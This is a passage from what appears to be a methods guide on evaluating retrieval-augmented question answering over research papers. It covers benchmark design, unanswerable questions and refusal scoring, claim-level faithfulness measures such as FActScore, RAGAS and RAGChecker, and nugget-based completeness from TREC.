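The Double-Bench test has 5,168 questions on 3,276 documents in six languages. For each single-step question, two retrievers searched the whole collection and a model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, picked out every page that answered it. If more than five pages did, the model added a distinguishing detail to the question and the search began again. Human annotators later corrected 8% of the evidence labels.

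This deals well with the second and third faults, but it may have introduced a bias. Given the marked pages, Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 87% of the single-step questions correctly and GPT-4o 68%. Shen and colleagues take Qwen's score as a sign that the labels are sound, but it could also mean that the test favours Qwen because Qwen was used in building it.

### Answers from memory

When a generator answers correctly from its training data, the RAG system's score rises for reasons unrelated to its search. Jonah and colleagues separated out the questions for which the retriever missed at least one necessary source. Four inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, still answered 58% of these correctly when the questions spanned several computer science papers. The figures were 35% and 71% on two sets of Wikipedia questions, and zero on pages from a less prominent scientific collection.

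Jonah and colleagues acknowledge that memory is not the only possible explanation. Most of these questions needed two sources, and the retriever may have found one of them. Some comparisons are also easy to guess. The evidence that obscure documents solve the problem is thin, since the 71% comes from seven questions and the zero from three, each put to four models. But the 58% is a good reason not to use raw accuracy on well-known papers as a measure of retrieval.

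The simplest remedy is to test on papers that appeared after the model's training data ended, or on private reports. Models are more likely to have seen the material in *RPC-Bench* during training, because most of its papers have at least 50 citations and its reviews are public. Even new papers can end up in the training data of later models. *RARE* addresses this with software that can generate new questions as its finance, economics and policy documents change.

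For any collection, evaluators can check whether the questions need the documents by running them without retrieval. On Double-Bench's single-step questions, GPT-4o was fully correct 11% of the time without documents and 68% with the right pages, so the test mostly measures the use of documents. However, another 75% of the answers without documents counted as partly correct, so a marking scheme that accepted partly correct answers would have hidden most of the difference. Evaluators can drop the questions that a model answers correctly without documents, or report them separately.

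Altering facts is more work but gives clearer results. Suppose the walking trial were famous and an evaluator changed the fall in p1 from 6 mmHg to 9. An answer of 9 must have come from the passage, and an answer of 6 would suggest that the model had answered from memory. The evaluator would have to make the same change in the abstract and every table, and keep the altered copy away from anyone who might mistake it for the real paper.

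### Questions that the documents cannot answer

Unless a test includes questions that the documents can't answer, a system that always produces an answer looks as good as one that says when it can't. For example, if researchers followed users of a walking app for only 12 weeks, the right response to "Did the benefit last a year?" is that they followed nobody beyond 12 weeks. Shen and colleagues found that two of the more elaborate systems they tested gave an answer to nearly every question, even when the retriever had missed the evidence.

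Some unanswerable questions arise naturally. They make up about 10% of Qasper, and paper authors marked 112 of PeerQA's 579 questions as unanswerable from the paper. *RPC-Bench* removed such questions, so it can't test refusals. Evaluators can also create unanswerable questions by deleting the sentence that contains the answer, as *RARE* does.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered answerable questions and their passages to create six kinds of problem: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion that facts can't settle. They included mild versions that a model should still answer, which catches systems that refuse too readily. Their rule that a model should refuse when passages contradict each other does not suit research documents, because if two trials disagree, a good answer reports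 both.

It is hard to prove that a collection doesn't contain an answer. Dasigi and colleagues report that annotators agreed 90% of the time on whether a question was answerable, but because about nine in ten questions were answerable, chance alone would produce roughly 82% agreement. Khoeurn and colleagues documented a search for each of their ten unanswerable questions, but they accept that a failed search is not proof. A second person should at least repeat the search.

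*MTRAG* (2025) has a simple scoring scheme:

| | System answers | System refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The documents contain the answer | Usual score for the answer | 0 (unjustified refusal) |
| The documents don't contain it | 0 | 1 (justified refusal) |

Under this scheme, a wrong answer to an answerable question can score 0, the same as a refusal, so a system loses nothing by guessing. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) instead gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for any refusal. Answering then raises the expected score only when the system is more likely to be right than wrong. This scoring suits research better, because a confident error usually does more harm than a refusal, but it gives no extra credit for recognising an unanswerable question.

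Whichever scheme they use, evaluators should also report how many answerable questions the system refused and how many unanswerable ones it answered. Khoeurn and colleagues compared MARO with a basic RAG system, both using Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from 2025. In the first run, the basic system refused all ten unanswerable questions, but also 18 of the 90 answerable ones. Its recall was therefore perfect, but only 10 of its 28 refusals were justified, a precision of 0.36. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 2 × 10 / (2 × 10 + 18) = 0.53. In 8 of the 18 unjustified refusals, the retriever had found at least some of the marked evidence, so the strict instruction to refuse probably contributed.

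MARO didn't simply refuse any of the ten unanswerable questions. On nine of them it hedged, admitting that evidence was missing and then offering related information. Khoeurn and colleagues count hedges separately, which is sensible because hedges can be useful or misleading. For example, it is useful to say "The trial stopped at 12 weeks, when pressure had fallen by 6 mmHg", but misleading to add that the benefit probably lasted. A person should read the hedges, because the keyword rule used to count them can't distinguish the two kinds and also classes any refusal of 400 characters or more as a hedge.

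Including ten unanswerable questions changed the order of some systems. Two simplified versions of MARO scored about 0.10 higher than the basic system, on a scale from 0 to 2, across the 90 answerable questions, but slightly lower across all 100. Although none of these differences was statistically clear, an overall average alone would have hidden that the unanswerable questions caused the change.

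Many automatic measures mishandle refusals because they were designed to score answers. RAGAS, a widely used set of automatic RAG measures, scores faithfulness by the share of claims that the passages support. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that RAGAS treats "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim, since no passage states it. In that paper's test, RAGAS gave less than full marks to all 20 responses, including five that the author had judged free of unsupported claims.

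The opposite error also occurs. *Eywa* (2026) describes a scorer that could give credit for refusing an answerable question if the retrieved text lacked the exact words of the reference answer, even when it contained a paraphrase. *ResearchQA* gives full marks on a false-premise question if every quotation is genuine, so an answer could accept the false premise and still pass. The safest approach is to sort responses into answers, refusals and hedges first, then measure quality only for the answers.

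### How many questions to use

Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of those people might ask, the standard error of the score is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04.

The 95% confidence interval for the system's true accuracy on such questions extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.72 to 0.88. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples and for scores near 0 or 1, runs from 0.71 to 0.87.

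Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions. With 400, the simple interval would be 0.76 to 0.84. Scores for smaller groups are much less certain. A score of 0.80 on 30 limitation questions has a Wilson interval from 0.63 to 0.90. The basic system handled all ten unanswerable questions correctly, but its true rate could still be as low as 0.72.

It is better to spread questions over many papers, because several questions about one paper add less information than the same number about different papers. A bad scan, for example, can spoil the answers to every question about that paper. With m questions per paper and a correlation of r between results on the same paper, the variance of the average result is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. If the 100 questions came from 20 papers, five each, and r were 0.2, the factor would be 1.8. The test would then be only as precise as one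 with about 56 independent questions, and the simple interval would widen to between 0.69 and 0.91.

These intervals leave out errors by the judge and variation between runs. MARO's average correctness on the same 90 questions was 1.54 out of 2 in one run and 1.40 in the next. About 100 questions on nearly as many papers is a reasonable start for a single score, but comparing two systems on the same questions requires a different calculation. Anyone who wants to report limitation questions or refusals separately should include at least 30 of each.

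## Measuring accuracy

"Accuracy" covers both correctness (whether a claim is true) and faithfulness (whether it follows from the retrieved passages). Faithfulness is easier to measure because it requires no reference answer or outside evidence, and many tools measure little else. Their users can easily mistake a high faithfulness score for evidence that the answers are true.

### True claims and supported claims

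All four combinations can occur in an answer about the walking trial:

| | The passages support it | The passages don't support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Systolic pressure fell 6 mmHg with the app." | "High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke." |
| False | "App users walked 1,900 more steps a day," if that is a misprint for 900 | "The trial randomised 210 adults." |

The claim about strokes does no harm here, but a reader has to look it up to know whether it was invented. The misprint is in the paper itself, so a faithfulness check will always pass the claim that repeats it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in *DeepFact* for AI-written research reports, whose cited sources may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

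Answer A's claim that the benefit lasted a year fits neither row, because nobody knows whether it is true. Huang and colleagues allow for such claims by using three labels: supported, inconclusive and contradictory. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, a judge model gives two verdicts on each claim. The first is based only on the sources the report cited. The second may draw on all the evidence collected, but not on the judge model's memory. Giving two verdicts takes longer, but it shows whether to fix the generator or the document collection.

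### Why word overlap is not enough

The oldest automatic scores compare an answer's words with those of a reference answer. Exact match gives 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

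Suppose the reference answer is "Systolic pressure fell 6 mmHg with the app".

| Answer | Token F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure fell 9 mmHg with the app | 0.88 | No |
| Systolic pressure never fell 6 mmHg with the app | 0.94 | No |
| Using the app cut the upper reading by six points | 0.22 | Yes |

The two false answers score about four times as high as the true one. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order, gives the same three scores if precision and recall count equally. Exact match gives all three answers 0.

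Long answers also score badly. *RAG-QA Arena* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that overlap scores penalise a model for every supporting word that is missing from a short reference. If the reference answer to "How many adults took part?" is "120", the answer "The trial randomised 120 adults" scores 0 for exact match and 0.33 for token F1.

BERTScore compares embeddings instead of the words themselves. It matches each word in one text to the closest word in the other and averages the similarities. This helps with paraphrases, since "cut" and "fell" have similar embeddings in this context, but "6" and "9" do too, so the score can miss a wrong number. Muhamed adds that none of these scores can show whether an answer follows from the retrieved passages. For a lookup with a single number or name as its answer, extracting that item and comparing it exactly still makes sense. Overlap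 is a poor measure of accuracy for anything longer. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) found in *RAGChecker* that ROUGE-L and BERTScore correlated only about 0.3 with people's judgments of correctness.

### Checking claim by claim

The usual alternative is to split the answer into claims and check each one. Answer A contains six:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure fell 6 mmHg in the trial's app group | p1 | Supported |
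| Systolic pressure fell 2 mmHg in the usual-care group | p1 | Supported |
| The trial randomised 120 adults | p1 | Supported |
| The app's effect on systolic pressure lasted a year | None | Not found |
| Systolic pressure fell more with the app than without it | p1 | Supported |
| Some participants left the trial | p2 | Supported |

The first step is to split the answer into claims. Sentence 1 contains two results, so it becomes two claims. The second step is to reword each claim so that it makes sense alone. "The benefit lasted a year" doesn't name the benefit, so a checker with passages from several trials could match it to the wrong trial.

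Current models seem to do both steps well on simple text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense without their context, and the model missed three claims. But the answers were biographies and short texts on science and geography, which probably contain fewer conditions and hedges than research papers.

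The third step is to find the evidence. A test of faithfulness should use the retrieved passages, but a test of correctness should search at least the whole paper. For example, if the answer gives the participants' average age and the paper reports it in a table that the retriever missed, the retrieved passages won't support the claim, but the whole paper will.

The fourth step is to judge each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. Strictly, the passages don't contradict the claim about a year, because nobody measured blood pressure beyond 12 weeks. The scoring tool in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* penalised only contradictions, so a similar tool could give Answer A a perfect score. The stricter checker in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable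 or non-factual, and gives credit only for supported claims. Keeping the other labels in the record is useful because an irrelevant claim and a false one need different remedies.

The last step is to divide the number of supported claims by the total. For Answer A this gives 5/6 = 0.83. Answer B has two claims, both supported, and scores 1.00 even though it leaves out every reason for caution. The score covers only the claims an answer makes, so it needs to be paired with a measure of completeness.

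### From FActScore to RAGVUE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made this method popular. For an answer whose set of claims is A, and a trusted source C, the score is

FActScore = (number of claims in A that C supports) / |A|,

where |A| is the number of claims. They tested it on biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. A sentence from ChatGPT contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones, which is why they didn't score whole sentences. ChatGPT scored 58% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 72%. Both figures are now only of historical interest.

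The formula relies on three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't conflict with itself. These are reasonable for a biography but not for a research literature, where trials disagree, experts argue about what a result supports, and a wrong conclusion matters more than a wrong sample size. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three.

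Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, applied the idea to RAG by using the retrieved passages as the source. One prompt has a model write one or more statements for each sentence of the answer. A second has it explain briefly whether the passages support each statement, then give a verdict of yes or no. Faithfulness is

F = |V| / |S|,

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| the number that the model judged supported. The original judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date, but the formula works with any judge. There is no verdict for a statement that is partly right.

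Ru and colleagues compared each claim with both the passages and a reference answer, which helps show where an error came from. Suppose the reference answer for the walking trial gives the two falls in pressure, the number who left each group and the 12-week limit, but not the number of participants. Each measure in the table is a count of claims divided by the number of claims in the answer. A passage is relevant if it contains at least one claim from the reference answer, so p1 and p2 are both relevant.

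| Measure | Claims that it counts | Answer A |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | In the reference answer | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | In a retrieved passage | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | Not in the reference answer, but in a relevant passage | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Not in the reference answer, but in an irrelevant passage | 0 |
| Hallucination | In neither the reference answer nor any passage | 1/6 = 0.17 |
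| Self-knowledge | In the reference answer, but in no passage | 0 |

The hallucination is the claim of a year-long benefit. The "noise" is the claim that the trial randomised 120 adults, which is true and arguably useful. RAGChecker counts it as incorrect only because the reference answer doesn't mention it.

This probably also affects the published results. In Ru and colleagues' tests, the best system, which used the 2024 model GPT-4 Turbo, had a precision of 62%. The other 38% of its claims counted as incorrect, but only about 6% of all its claims were hallucinations, and the remaining 32% came from the passages. Ru and colleagues conclude that generators rely too readily on the passages. That is surely part of the explanation, but some of the claims from the passages must have been true details that the reference answers omitted. Anyone who uses this kind of precision needs thorough reference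 answers, or a separate verdict for claims that are true but missing from the reference.

Among later methods, *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) extends claim checking to images, audio and video, and combines factual accuracy with coverage in one score. Muhamed's *CCRS* has a model score the whole answer without splitting it into claims. This avoids splitting errors and takes less computation, but the score doesn't show which claim is wrong.

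Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026), in *RAGVUE*, kept the splitting and made the check stricter. In one prompt, a model splits the answer and labels each claim as supported, partially hallucinated or fully hallucinated. Names of people, places and organisations must match the passages exactly, and so must dates. The score is

strict faithfulness = supported claims / (supported claims + hallucinated claims),

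and a partially hallucinated claim counts as hallucinated. On 100 artificial answers to general-knowledge questions, strict faithfulness averaged 0.40 and RAGAS faithfulness 0.52. One answer was "No, even though there is no strong supporting evidence". RAGAS gave it 1.0 and RAGVUE 0.

RAGVUE's result is clearly better in that case, but the test is weak evidence overall, partly because Murugaraj and colleagues didn't compare the scores with human labels. The strict scores averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.492, which means practically every answer scored either 0 or 1. So the test shows almost nothing about answers that mix good and bad claims, as most answers about research papers do. The exact-match rule also leaves out measurements, so anyone using RAGVUE on papers should extend the rule to quantities, units and sample sizes.

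### How splitting changes the score

The same answer can get very different scores depending on how the checker divides it:

| Unit for Answer A | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Sentences | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Claims | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Claims, without the repeated one | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Claims, with sentence 2 split into random assignment, 120 people and adults | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |

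Repetition inflates the score because each repeat of a true claim counts as another correct claim. The effect is small here, but if Answer A restated the fall in pressure ten more times, it would score 15/16, or 0.94, despite the same serious error. Evaluators should remove repeated claims before they calculate the score. This takes some judgment, because a repeated claim may use different words, as in sentence 4 of Answer A. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) makes uniqueness one of its five criteria for a good set of claims. The other four are that each claim is checkable, clear and faithful to the original sentence, and that the claims together cover the whole sentence.

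Splitting too little causes a different problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition* found that when the splitter left a complex statement whole, the checker tended to accept it on evidence for only part of it. Scientific sentences are especially prone to this because they often combine two or three findings. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a claim about nerve cells gave the wrong direction for one effect. The checker misjudged the whole claim but caught the error after the claim was split into three parts.

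But *CREDENCE* also reports that general-purpose splitting in the style of FActScore often goes too far and weakens hedges and attributions. For example, "Smith suggests that the app may help older adults" can turn into "the app helps older adults", which the source never stated. The checker would then be judging the splitter's error. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that a fixed template of six slots breaks short claims into vague fragments, while splitting each claim into as many facts as it contains does not. The splitting prompt in that study requires every name, number, date, place, qualifier and modifier to appear in at least one fact. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that a qualifier stays with the fact it limits.

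To give each sentence one verdict, the evaluator has to combine the verdicts on its parts. *CREDENCE* describes two ways to do this. Under a majority vote, a sentence with two true parts and one false part passes. Under a stricter rule, a sentence is refuted if any part is refuted, and uncertain if no part is refuted but at least one is uncertain. The stricter rule is better for research answers, because a reader who relies on a sentence relies on all of it. Huang and colleagues use much the same rule, and they judge whole sentences partly to avoid errors from splitting them into parts.

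No way of splitting answers into claims is right for every purpose, so scores from different studies are rarely comparable. When comparing two systems, evaluators should use the same splitting prompt and model for both, and read the claims from a few answers before trusting the totals.

### Weighing the errors

With the repeated claim removed, one of Answer A's five claims is unsupported, so it scores 0.80. Suppose Answer C is the same except that it correctly gives the follow-up as 12 weeks and incorrectly gives the number of adults as 210. It also scores 0.80, but its error is much less likely to mislead someone deciding whether to recommend the app.

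One remedy is to weight the claims. If claim i has weight wᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 when the claim is supported and 0 otherwise, the weighted score is

Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose a claim gets a weight of 3 if an error in it could change the reader's decision, and 1 if not. The two results and the duration get 3 each, and the number of adults and the dropouts get 1 each, for a total of 11. Answer A then scores 8/11 = 0.73 and Answer C scores 10/11 = 0.91. Answer C now ranks above Answer A, as it should, but the size of the gap depends on the arbitrary choice of 3.

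Weighting claims also doesn't account for how serious each error is. If a study found that pressure fell 6 mmHg, the answers "pressure fell 5 mmHg" and "pressure rose 6 mmHg" would receive the same penalty, although the first is a small error and the second reverses the finding. The grade therefore has to depend on the error as well as the claim. Ru and colleagues acknowledge that RAGChecker penalizes unsupported and contradicted claims equally, and suggest different penalties as future work. RAGVUE labels partial errors but doesn't use the label in its score.

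Keeping the plain share of supported claims and reporting serious errors separately is simpler and probably safer. An error is serious if it would change what a sensible reader concludes or does. Answer A would then get "0.80, with one serious error", and adding more true claims would not hide the error. The judge should also write down what each error changes. The prompt in *CompareDR* requires the judge to note what becomes more or less justified, and forbids turning that note into a score.

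### Errors typical of research papers

A generator can be nearly right about a research paper in many ways. Some of the source sentences in this table were added to the invented paper.

| Error | In the paper | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | Pressure fell 6 mmHg | Pressure fell 6% |
| Wrong population | 120 adults took part | 120 people with high blood pressure took part |
| Correlation told as cause | People who walked more tended to have lower pressure | Walking more lowered their pressure |
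| Lost hedge | The app may also improve sleep | The app also improves sleep |
| Wrong source of a result | An earlier trial by another group found no benefit | The authors found no benefit |
| Result made general | Pressure fell more with the app in this trial | Walking apps lower blood pressure |
| Result turned into advice | Pressure fell more with the app | Doctors should recommend the app |

Huang and colleagues found similar errors in real failures of research reports, including misattributed citations, reversed cause and effect, separate facts merged into a misleading claim, and missing qualifiers. Most of the false versions in the table share their main words with the source, and none changes a name or a date, so neither word overlap nor RAGVUE's exact-match rule would reliably catch them. A lenient judge may also accept several of them as reasonable paraphrases.

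The instructions to the judge should therefore name these errors. The *CompareDR* prompt instructs the judge to preserve "all conditions, scale, dates, denominator and qualifications", and to label a claim as partly supported when the source backs only one component. It also specifies that a result obtained under different conditions is not a contradiction. For medical or social research, additional questions about who took part, whether the study design can show causation, and whose result it is would be useful.

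The best evidence on overgeneralisation comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). They collected 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles from ten models and looked for three changes: from a stated quantity or group to a general statement, from past to present tense, and from a finding to a recommendation. A conclusion in one of these broader forms appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries. When they told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number of such summaries rose to 80. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo also generalised more when told to be accurate.

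Across the abstract tests, broad conclusions were 69 to 73 percentage points more common in Llama 3.3 70B's summaries than in the originals, but at most 20 points more common in the Claude models' summaries. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in model summaries as in expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

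These figures overstate the number of harmful errors because Peters and Chin-Yee classified conclusions by their form, not by whether the evidence justified them, and many careful writers summarise results in the present tense. All ten models are out of date, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Still, the study is a good reason to check for this error specifically and not to assume that asking for accuracy prevents it.

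### How often models err, and how often checkers notice

Recent models still make unsupported claims when given the source, but benchmark scores are easy to misread as error rates per claim. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a Google benchmark from December 2025, includes a test of answers based on a supplied document. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. Newer models have since replaced all four. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the test, its judges scored each answer as a whole, and an answer could also fail by not addressing the request, so these scores don't mean that a quarter or more of the claims were false. If an answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 98.5% chance of being supported, about 26% of such answers will contain at least one unsupported claim. A score in the seventies is therefore compatible with a low error rate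 per claim, though it is still poor for anyone who needs the whole answer to be right.

Huang and colleagues found that 27% of the claims they tested from research reports were unsupported, excluding errors they had planted themselves. A claim counted as unsupported if the evidence contradicted it or was inconclusive. Because the researchers deliberately selected important and risky claims, the rate across whole reports is probably lower, but these are the claims a careful reader would most want to rely on.

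They also tested how well automatic checkers could find the errors, using 621 claims from 15 reports in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. Four older checkers, all running on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, were right 52.5% to 58.5% of the time. The published figures imply that about six in ten of the claims were supported, so a checker that approved everything would have done slightly better. The four checkers mostly failed by rejecting supported claims. They compare a claim with short search snippets, but the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a paper.

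Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, first reads the whole report to understand the claim. It then searches for documents, summarises them, and queries each one for details the summary left out. If it still lacks enough evidence, it searches again. It was right 83.4% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. Checking a claim with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16, or $116 for a report with 100 claims. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

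There are two reasons not to rely on the 87.2%. First, experts revised their labels for the test after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments, and this probably favours it. On two outside datasets, it agreed with the original labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time, although the researchers attribute many of the disagreements to faulty labels. Second, overall accuracy does not show how often it approves unsupported claims, which is the most important error. The precision and recall reported for the GPT-5 version imply that it approved roughly one in five of these claims.

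Specialists with doctoral-level training also did poorly when they worked alone, correctly judging 60.8% of the hidden test claims in reports from their own fields. About four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have missed many of the errors. After three rounds of reviewing a checker's evidence and arguments, they reached 90.9%. They were much better at settling a specific dispute than at finding the problem unaided, which suggests giving human reviewers the checker's evidence as well as its verdict.

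Checking an answer against supplied passages is still an unsolved problem, though it should be easier than searching the literature. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), from the company Vectara, reports that both specially trained detectors and general LLM judges struggled to identify unsupported statements in summaries. Vectara's FaithJudge method gives the judge a few other answers about the same source in which people have already marked the errors. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), the judge agreed with human labels much more closely with these examples than without them. A research group that keeps asking about the same few dozen papers could do this with little extra work by saving the errors it finds and adding them to the judge's prompt.

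An automatic checker is currently more useful for sorting claims than for certifying an answer. A person should read the claims it rejects, and also the claims that decide the answer, even if the checker accepts them. In Answer A, the deciding claims are the two changes in blood pressure and the supposed year of benefit. Checking all three against the passages takes about a minute.

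## Measuring completeness and relevance

Answer B got a perfect accuracy score because checking claims one by one can't reveal what an answer leaves out. To measure completeness, an evaluator first has to write down what a full answer contains. They can list the facts it should include, which researchers call nuggets, or write a rubric for the particular question, which can also require things like a comparison or an explanation.

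### Nuggets

The idea comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests many groups' search systems on the same questions. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) reported a trial of eight systems on 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" An assessor read all the answers and listed the facts worth including. A fact counted as a nugget if the assessor could decide, yes or no, whether an answer contained it. The assessor then marked as vital the nuggets that a good answer had to contain, and recall counted only those.

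Two assessors worked separately on each question. The best system's average nugget score was 0.69 under one set of judgments and 0.76 under the other, but both sets ranked the eight systems in the same order, except for two with almost equal scores. Nugget scores are therefore more reliable for comparing systems than as absolute measures.

TREC's recent RAG tracks call the remaining nuggets "okay", and judge whether an answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all. For the question about the walking app, the list might look like this:

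| Nugget | Grade | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure fell 6 mmHg with the app and 2 mmHg with usual care | Vital | Full | Full |
| The trial randomly assigned 120 adults | Vital | Full | None |
| More people left the app group than usual care | Vital | Partial | None |
| The researchers followed nobody beyond 12 weeks | Vital | None | None |
| App users walked 1,900 more steps a day | Okay | None | None |

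The main score in these tracks is strict vital recall:

strict vital recall = vital nuggets that the answer fully contains / all vital nuggets.

Answer A scores 2/4 = 0.50 and Answer B scores 1/4 = 0.25. Answer A would score 2.5/4 = 0.625 if its vague remark that some participants dropped out received half credit. Strict scoring seems fairer here because the remark omits the imbalance between the groups, which is why the dropouts matter.

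Answer A gets 0 for the 12-week limit, the same as if it hadn't mentioned duration, but it claims that the benefit lasted a year, which is worse. A false statement has the same effect on the score as a harmless one that matches no nugget, and Mayfield and colleagues count this among the main difficulties with nuggets. Completeness scores should therefore be reported with accuracy scores.

The grades also involve judgment. If the evaluator had graded random assignment as okay, both answers would have scored 0.33. If the evaluator had instead split the two falls into separate nuggets, and separated random assignment from the number of adults, the scores would have been 0.67 and 0.33. Evaluators should decide on the list of nuggets before comparing systems and publish it with the scores.

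### Having a model write and match the nuggets

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated both steps with a program called AutoNuggetizer, which used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The model works through the passages that are at least related to the question, revising a list of up to 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words each. It then grades each nugget as vital or okay, and the program keeps the 20 most important. Finally, the model labels each nugget "support", "partial support" or "not support" based on how fully the answer contains it, not on whether a source backs it up.

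The researchers tested this on the TREC 2024 RAG track, which took its questions from Bing's search logs and limited answers to 400 words. NIST's assessors needed about 2.5 hours per question to write nuggets from scratch and about an hour to edit the model's draft.

Pradeep and colleagues compared automatic and human rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For strict vital recall, tau was 0.887 when people edited the model's nuggets and matched them to the answers themselves. It was 0.727 when people wrote the nuggets from scratch and did the matching. Ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on about 94% of pairs in the first comparison and 86% in the second. Some of the difference comes from the number of questions, which was 36 in the first comparison and 20 in the second. The editors may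 also have kept close to the model's draft, which would raise the agreement.

The rankings matched much less well on individual questions, where the average tau was 0.490 with fully automatic scoring and 0.662 when the model only did the matching, using nuggets that people had edited. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that full automation is inadequate for working out what went wrong in a single answer. It makes sense for a research group to have the model draft the list, an expert edit it, and the model match it to the answers. An hour per question is a lot, but those assessors were dealing with many web pages, and a list for one or two papers should take less time.

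Replacing one matcher model with another is probably safer than replacing an expert with a model. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) measured strict vital recall on questions about an accelerator facility. A second judge model from a different company agreed closely with the first (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, corrected for chance), and strict vital recall did not change. But two models can make the same mistakes, and the paper treats an expert audit as the definitive standard.

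### The TREC 2025 results

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, which used 105 "narratives" (requests of two or three sentences) instead of short questions. One was about the effect of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and about how equipment, training and mindset affect athletes and the popularity of different sports.

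GPT-4.1 models split each narrative into parts, and people reviewed the results. Four models then proposed nuggets, GPT-4.1 merged them, and either a model or an assessor assigned each nugget to a part. A part counts as covered if the answer fully contains at least one of its nuggets. In the sports example, two nuggets belonged to the part on business. A sample answer partly contained one and omitted the other, so it didn't cover that part.

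The question about the walking app has two parts. The falls in pressure belong to the first, and the other three vital nuggets belong to the second. Answer A covers both parts and scores 1.00, while Answer B covers only one and scores 0.50. Answer A's score is far too generous, because the answer gets full credit for explaining how far to trust the result just by stating that the trial randomised 120 adults. Coverage of parts helps catch answers that omit half the question, but it cannot replace recall.

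NIST's assessors scored 20 runs (a run is one system's full set of answers) on 22 narratives. The best run scored 0.39 for strict vital recall and 0.70 for coverage of parts. It covered most parts of each request but left out, or only partly stated, about 60% of the essential facts. These were 2025 systems, and current ones may do better.

Upadhyay and colleagues also scored the same runs with increasing amounts of automation. Averaging their published scores for the 20 runs gives these results:

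| Choice of relevant passages | Nuggets | Matching | Strict vital recall | Parts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Models, then edited by people | People | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| People | Models, then edited by people | GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| People | Models | GPT-4.1 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Models | Models | GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

All 20 runs got a higher strict vital recall when GPT-4.1 matched the nuggets than when people matched the same ones. The year before, the difference went the other way. In one set of answers, GPT-4o found 27% of the nuggets fully present and people found 36%. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model, the prompt and the questions, so an automatic score from one study isn't comparable with a human score from another. The fully automatic averages are closer to the human ones than the two rows above them are, probably because different errors partly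 cancelled out.

For strict vital recall, the automatic ranking of runs agreed best with the human ranking when only the matching was automated, and worst when the whole process was. The run that people ranked third came fourth with automatic matching and seventh with full automation. For coverage of parts, however, automating only the matching gave lower agreement than automating the nuggets as well. With so few runs, this may be due to chance.

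The track also checked whether citations supported the sentences they were attached to. The run with the lowest completeness (0.06) scored highest on this measure, so a system can look reliable by stating very little.

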